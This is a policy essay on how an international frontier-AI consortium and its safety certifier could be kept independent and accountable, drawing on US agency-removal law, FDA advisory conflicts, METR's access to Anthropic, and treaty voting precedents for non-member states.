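American law used to offer a model for protecting officials from political pressure. The president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, and Congress later created many other agencies on the assumption that it could restrict dismissals this way.

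In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies* quotes his letters, which called their service "inconsistent with my administration's priorities" and so did not try to meet the legal test. The Supreme Court let Slaughter's removal stand while it considered the case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

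On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled the 1935 decision. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains that, under the ruling, Congress may not protect the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from dismissal at will. Chief Justice John Roberts mentioned the courts and the Federal Reserve as bodies that don't necessarily hold such power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

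Trump had also tried to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor, Lisa Cook, but in her case he claimed legal cause. The Court ruled narrowly that the administration had failed to let her argue her side, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The tribunal had made a similar complaint about Bustani's dismissal but, unlike him, Cook kept her seat while her case was pending.

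The *Slaughter* ruling interprets the US Constitution, so it would not allow a president to dismiss an international body's officials. But American agencies would probably do much of the monopoly's work in the United States. A president could now probably dismiss the technical board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, or the heads of the agencies that Amodei wants to test frontier models. If an international certifier relied on an American agency to inspect American companies, the president could influence the evidence by replacing the agency's head. The certifier should therefore have its own inspectors.

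### Money that members cannot withhold

Protection from dismissal is worth less if a large member can stop paying. A treaty could instead fund the certifier with a share of the consortium's income, but the certifier would then profit from the monopoly. In the earlier example, the consortium earned $100 billion a year as a monopoly and $40 billion after an opening. A levy of 0.2% would give the certifier $200 million a year before the opening and $80 million afterwards, so approving the opening would cut its budget by more than half.

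An endowment would prevent members from pressuring the certifier by withholding its funding. If the money earned 3% a year above inflation, about $3 billion would cover an annual budget of $200 million for twenty years. Members would have to contribute the whole sum at the start, when they trust the new body least. They could still hurt it by withholding the chips and model access it needs to test frontier models.

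### Ties to the industry

Money from companies is harder to control than money from governments, because it reaches individuals. The best evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose outside advisers vote on whether it should approve new drugs. Many of these advisers have also worked for drug companies.

In a 2006 study in the medical journal JAMA, Lurie and colleagues examined 221 FDA advisory meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter disclosed a financial conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of the advisers stepped aside. Excluding the conflicted voters would have made most votes on particular drugs less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed the majority position in any vote.

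In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Pham-Kanter analyzed fifteen years of votes by almost 1,400 advisers. Advisers with no financial ties supported a company's drug about 52% of the time, compared with 63% for those with ties only to that company and 84% for those who sat on its advisory board and had no ties to its rivals. Advisers with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no significant bias. The payments didn't necessarily change anyone's vote, because companies may hire people who already like their products.

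These results are worrying for a monopoly because the consortium would have no lawful competitors in frontier AI. An expert paid for current frontier work would be tied to the consortium alone, and such exclusive ties were the ones associated with biased votes on drugs. Disclosure wouldn't be enough, so anyone with a recent paid tie should give evidence to the panel but not vote.

Disclosure forms filled out before a vote can't list payments that advisers receive only afterward. In *Hidden Conflicts?* (2018), an investigation for the journal Science, Charles Piller traced payments to 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs. Forty of them later received more than $10,000 in income or research support from the makers of drugs they had voted on or from competing companies, and seven received more than $1 million.

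Banning panel members from working for the consortium or a new AI company for two years after they leave would help. Members would be easier to recruit if the treaty provided for paying them during those two years. At $400,000 a year, the salary Karpf saw in Anthropic's advertisements for entry-level jobs, this would cost $7.2 million for a panel of nine, which is small for a decision of this size. But a company could get around the ban by funding a member's university department, and a government could offer a member an ambassadorship.

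### Published reasons and secret votes

A certifier that publishes its reasons makes both kinds of pressure easier to spot. If a panel says in March what evidence would change its mind, and then reverses itself in May without that evidence, people will ask why. Outsiders can also learn from published dissents when the majority has ignored a serious objection.

With named votes, though, governments know whom to punish. The European Central Bank doesn't publish how individual members of its governing council vote, partly to protect them from pressure at home. An AI panel could similarly shield its members by publishing dissenting arguments immediately but withholding the dissenters' names until they leave office. It should still publish who its members are, since secrecy about membership damaged trust in the WHO after H1N1.

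Panels can also satisfy a duty to give reasons with a few empty phrases, as the OPCW's members did when they cited a "lack of confidence" in Bustani. A court that reviews whether a decision is reasonable could send such reasons back to the panel. But even a detailed explanation is unreliable without good evidence, so the certifier needs a legal right to enter the consortium's buildings, copy its records, question its staff and run its own tests.

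### Evaluators inside AI companies

Evaluators working inside AI companies have no such right so far. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, describes the terms. The team has company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

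A month before these terms came out, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. His most serious objection was that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from those companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which can be worth a great deal. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding back to investors in Anthropic, though he admits he can't prove that a donor intended one large grant to reach METR indirectly. He adds that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to watch a company with thousands.

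METR depends less on any single donor than it might. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Karpf is more worried that an evaluator who works in Anthropic's office, doing the same job as its staff for a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply to join them. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the firm failed to stop.

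For a certifier, the most important of Gyges's objections is METR's lack of legal power, though he ranks it last. Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. Friendships and low pay might influence an evaluator, but a company that can end the arrangement can escape scrutiny without influencing the evaluator at all.

Anthropic has not answered these criticisms one by one. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a test of independence: evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works on Anthropic's laptops would find that test hard to meet. Amodei later acknowledged that the company had taken the step voluntarily. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an older statement, quotes METR as saying it never intended to claim that it provides "meaningful oversight or accountability".

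Ajeya Cotra argues more generally, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then form their own view, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Cotra works at METR but writes in a personal capacity.

METR's first reports under the new terms partly met that standard. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left this out, though the disagreement did the company little harm.

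According to the companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The access still worked fairly well, because METR saw the evidence and could publish its main conclusions, along with a table of what it had to leave out. But the public could not check METR's judgement in the way Cotra wants. For an AI certifier, a judge with security clearance should settle disputes about redactions, because the consortium could always say that publication would help developers outside it.

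The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement of September 2026, gives evaluators no more protection. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the quoted passages do not give the auditor a fixed term, a legal right to data or protection if the company switches to another auditor. Basu reports that Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start".

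A treaty could let the certifier choose the evaluators and forbid the consortium to remove them. It would also need a penalty for locking them out. Halting the consortium's own training runs until it let the evaluators back in would work better than refusing to approve an opening, because a consortium that wanted to keep its monopoly would welcome a refusal. A halt would hurt the consortium whether it wanted an early opening or a late one.

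### Who can correct the certifier?

If all these protections worked, a small group of people would have secure jobs, independent funding and a right to see the world's most sensitive data, and neither voters nor governments could remove them. Roberts made this objection to independent agencies in *Slaughter*. In his opinion, quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*, he argued that officials who use the president's power stay accountable only if the president, who answers to the people, can dismiss them.

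An international body has no such chain of accountability, because no single leader answers to all the people affected. But the worry behind it is still reasonable, since a secure panel could refuse an opening for years because its members enjoyed their importance, or approve one because they had strong opinions about free markets.

Central banks have a partial answer to this complaint. A government can set them an inflation target, and everyone can see whether they hit it. Under a 1989 law, New Zealand's government could dismiss the central bank's governor for missing agreed targets. An AI certifier has no comparable record, because if it refuses an opening, nobody finds out whether the opening would have been safe.

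The members could keep the power to change the certifier's mandate by a large majority, with a delay of perhaps a year so that they could not interfere with a pending decision. They would still have some influence, because a panel that expects to lose its powers next year may be more willing to do what they want now. The protections are easiest to justify for a panel that only establishes facts, because other experts can check its work and a court can send it back. They are much harder to justify if the panel also decides how much risk everyone else has to accept, because people who disagreed could only wait for the panelists' terms to end.

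## What say should non-members and developing countries have?

People outside the consortium would have the fewest ways to correct a certifier. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would decide when the limits end. MacAskill's draft has nine founding members and reserves 10% of equity for countries in good standing, but that share would carry no power if those countries voted as a bloc. Other countries would still be harmed if the monopoly ended too early or too late.

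MacAskill concedes in his note for Forethought that the list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He keeps it because he thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop a single country from deciding everything.

### What a treaty can do to countries that never signed it

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. If Brazil stayed out of the consortium, exclusivity would not bind Brazilian companies, and Brazil could let them train a frontier model without breaking any treaty. A powerful non-member can make full use of this freedom. The United States, for example, never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law.

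Members would therefore have to stop outsiders by other means. MacAskill would let only members buy frontier chips, and would exclude any country that broke the training limit from AI-related trade. The founders would together hold 67% of the votes, just over the two thirds needed to take away a country's good standing. As a non-member, Brazil would remain legally free to build frontier AI but would have very few of the chips needed to do so.

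The UN Security Council can bind every UN member, including those that disagree. In 2004 it used this power in Resolution 1540, which required all countries to keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups. A similar resolution could impose the consortium's monopoly on every country. Any permanent member could veto a proposal to lift it, as with the old sanctions on Iran, so outsiders might stay barred after the consortium's treaty had ended.

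Articles 36 and 37 of the Vienna Convention also allow a treaty to give rights to states that haven't joined it, and the members can't withdraw a right that they meant to be irrevocable. The consortium's founders could therefore promise non-members a hearing before any opening, and word the promise so that the founders could not later cancel it by themselves.

### Does being affected earn a vote?

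The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Several governments now apply much the same idea to AI. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wants "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that decisions about the risks of uncontrolled AI "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals", because everyone would bear those risks (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026).

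Being affected by a decision can't be enough by itself to give someone a say in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it.

A narrower principle gives a say only to people whom a decision coerces. Countries that lose their chips and trade for training a large model would qualify, so they have a claim to be heard on how long the monopoly lasts. The principle works less well for a decision to end the monopoly early, which might get people in Barbados killed but would not coerce them. The better argument for giving them a say is that most people think they have a right not to be put in serious danger without being asked. A rejected suitor is also affected by someone else's decision, but he had no right to the marriage.

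### Speed, secrecy and chips

MacAskill's reasons for a small group are practical. A smaller group can agree faster, and five of his nine founding countries already share secret intelligence. The other four have essential parts of the chip supply chain.

Speed matters a lot when countries set up a monopoly or close development again after an accident, but much less when they open it.

Secrecy is a more serious problem, because voting governments need evidence and some of the 190 would surely leak or sell it. But a government can judge whether a risk is acceptable without knowing how to build the model. Outside states could jointly choose a few inspectors with security clearance, who would see the secret evidence and report whether the public summary of it was fair.

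The chips are the hardest point to answer, because a state that has them can ignore a vote it loses. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%, which leaves roughly 5% for everyone else.

Expertise is more widely spread. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. The count overstates what those countries could do, because it includes people who grew up in India or France and now work in California.

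Some outsiders also have materials the builders need. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the world's largest cobalt producer, linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals in her UN speech, and South Africa's foreign minister made a similar link. Most cobalt goes into batteries, though, so a Congolese embargo would hurt chipmakers far less than a Dutch one.

Another objection, which MacAskill doesn't raise, is that rich states can buy poor states' votes. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59% on average while it held a temporary seat on the Security Council. Some of the states voting on whether to open AI development would be very poor, and their votes could be worth far more to a government or a company than most Security Council votes.

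### What outsiders want

The number of delegations raising AI at the UN rose from five to 128 in the four years to September 2026, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). These countries want more influence but disagree on how they would use it.

Some developing countries would probably vote to end the monopoly. Nigeria's vice president told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create", which a monopoly on AI development would do.

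India's position has become harder for a monopoly to satisfy. In *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'* (George, 2025), India's representative asked for AI whose benefits would be accessible to all. A monopoly that shared its products widely might meet that request. But a year later India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, said each nation had a right to develop "its own models", and a monopoly on frontier AI could not allow that.

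Pakistan's position is somewhere in between. Its defence minister warned in 2025 that AI must not become a "technological monopoly", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025). In 2026 Dar took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but added that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere".

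Barbados wants both access to AI and protection from it. At a summit Barbados hosted with the UN in November 2026, Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). She also wanted a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, as a condition of buying them (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). Barbados would not need a vote in the consortium to get such a switch, but it would be easier to get from one supplier than from thirty, and it would not protect Barbados from an attack by a model it had never bought.

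None of these governments was commenting on a consortium that planned to end its own monopoly. Abecassis and colleagues, who include a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government, come closer to the question. They argue that countries without frontier AI must either depend on American or Chinese systems or fall behind. They propose that middle-sized countries build frontier models together, which a monopoly would forbid.

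Money could change these positions. Suppose the consortium makes $100 billion a year in profit, as in the earlier example, and pays 10% of it to 180 countries with a combined 7.5 billion people. MacAskill would divide half of that payment equally among the countries and the other half by population. Barbados, with under 300,000 people, would get about $28 million, or $100 per person. Nigeria, with around 240 million people, would get about $190 million, or 80 cents per person. If an opening cut the consortium's profits to $40 billion, Barbados would lose about $60 per person and Nigeria about 50 cents.

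MacAskill wants outsiders to benefit so that they have less reason to steal models or start a race. Payments to them may well achieve that, but would also give the smallest countries a reason to vote against any opening of the monopoly.

### Can outsiders improve the decision?

In the earlier example of nine member states, a six-of-nine rule passed 99.2% of safe openings and 2.5% of unsafe ones. If a simple majority of nine outside states also had to approve, and those states judged as well as the members, 99.1% of safe openings would pass but only 0.25% of unsafe ones. The added vote would make the decision much safer while delaying very few safe openings.

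The outsiders' effect depends on what they want, though. If four of the nine always voted to open because they wanted frontier AI of their own, 2.1% of unsafe openings would pass, only slightly fewer than without them. If five always refused because they depended on the monopoly's payments, no opening would pass.

Non-members would also have to judge independently, but most of them would be working from the consortium's own test results. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first AI dialogue had never taken part in any discussion of AI before.

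Still, outsiders could produce some evidence the members lack. According to allAfrica, a brief by the UN scientific panel found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in languages spoken from Africa to the Caribbean. If a model's safeguards worked in English but failed in Yoruba, testers in Lagos would be more likely to notice than the consortium's staff. That is a good reason to pay for testing in these countries, whether or not they get a vote.

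### Seats, blocs and double counts

The International Seabed Authority has the most elaborate system of reserved seats. Its 36-member Council reserves four seats for large consumers of the minerals found on the seabed, four for large investors in seabed mining and four for large exporters of those minerals. Six more go to developing countries with special interests, such as islands and landlocked states, and the other eighteen are allocated to spread the membership across the world's regions.

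The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS*, which revised the mining rules in the Convention on the Law of the Sea, creates four voting chambers from the groups on the International Seabed Authority's Council. The consumers, investors and exporters each form one, and the developing countries in the other two groups together form the fourth. If the Council can't reach consensus, an important decision needs two thirds of the votes and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. The fourth chamber has about twenty members on the Authority's current list, so blocking a decision takes eleven of them but only three investors.

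Developing countries have much less power over individual mines. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a mining plan, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of the members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally goes ahead after 60 days. Two of the four members in the investors' chamber could therefore save a plan that the other 34 Council members opposed.

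An AI treaty could easily repeat this. It might give outsiders strong rights to block the consortium's general policy, but let each licence for an outside laboratory take effect unless nearly everyone objected.

A single small state can also press the Seabed Authority to act sooner. If a country's company intends to apply for a mining licence, that country can require the Council to finish the mining rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider a pending application under whatever rules exist. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, used this clause in 2021 on behalf of a company it sponsored, and the Council missed the 2023 deadline. Other Pacific states, including Palau and Fiji, wanted a moratorium on mining. If an AI treaty had a similar clause, a company that wanted the monopoly to end early could look for a small state willing to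 use it.

Two environmental funds use simpler methods. One of them, the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, has an executive committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If consensus fails, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority of each bloc, much like the treaty's own double majority. Four members of either bloc can therefore stop a decision, even though one bloc supplies the money.

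The Global Environment Facility pays for environmental projects in poorer countries. If its Council has to vote, a decision needs the support of countries that make up 60% of the participants and donors that gave 60% of the contributions.

| Body and decision | What a formal vote requires | Can developing countries block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed Authority, general rules | Two thirds, with no chamber's majority opposed | Yes, with a majority of their chamber |
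| Seabed Authority, rejecting a recommended mine | Two thirds and a majority in every chamber | Yes, but blocking a rejection lets the mine go ahead |
| Multilateral Fund | Two thirds and a majority of each bloc | Yes, with four of their seven votes |
| Global Environment Facility | 60% of countries and 60% of contributions | Yes, because they are most of the countries |

Suppose MacAskill's consortium copied the Facility's voting rule, with 180 countries in good standing alongside the nine founders. An opening would need the support of 114 countries and 60% of the equity. The United States could still block it with its 52% of the equity, but so could any 76 countries, which together might have no more than about 2% of the world's population. Counting countries gives Barbados the same weight as India, so it is a poor way to give most of the world's people a say. MacAskill's split for the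 10%, half by country and half by population, would be a fairer way to count votes.

### Consultation without a vote

Consulting outsiders would be much easier than giving them votes. The UN already has a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. One of the Dialogue's two chairs comes from a developing country.

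The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as "a platform to discuss" cooperation for up to two days a year, with no power to make decisions. The chairs of the next meeting, in New York in May 2027, will look for common ground among governments ahead of a wider review of the UN's digital agreements. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026) warns that the scope of this review may determine whether poorer countries have any say in the rules, and that "almost nobody is watching". Aneja and Gupta, from an Indian research group, are more hopeful. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), they call the forum a rare opportunity while other routes to cooperation are shrinking.

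Consultation has more force if the certifier must publish its draft finding, wait perhaps ninety days, and answer each serious objection in writing than if it only has to hear two days of speeches, which would not restrain a consortium that had already made up its mind. A court could then send the finding back if the answers lacked substance. The International Seabed Authority has a related safeguard in its Assembly, where every member has a vote. On matters within the Council's competence, the Assembly can send back the Council's recommendation but can't substitute its own. An assembly of all countries could have the same right over a decision to open AI development, perhaps limited to one use so that it could not delay the decision forever.

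Outsiders could also campaign for the General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. Vanuatu, a Pacific state of about 300,000 people, did this on climate change.

### Nuclear powers as judges of their own progress

Non-nuclear states have already had to rely on a promise that the holders of a dangerous technology would give up their privilege later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear powers and required its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. But the article sets no deadline and names nobody to judge whether the nuclear powers have done enough.

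The non-nuclear states have complained about this for decades. In 2010 the treaty's members encouraged the nuclear powers to agree on a standard form for reporting their progress, which let those powers design the form themselves. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five powers still have nuclear weapons, and each decides for itself when the world is safe enough to give them up.

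In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear bombs, brought claims against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, so only the cases against them went ahead. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the Court's president decided it with a casting vote.

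In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Because a treaty binds only the states that join, the ban doesn't apply to any of them. The same rule would protect Brazil from the consortium's treaty.

A country outside an AI consortium would start from a weaker position than the Marshall Islands, which was at least a party to the treaty it wanted to enforce. The founders could make up for this by giving non-members an irrevocable right to ask for a review of the monopoly every few years, and to take the consortium to a tribunal if it refused.
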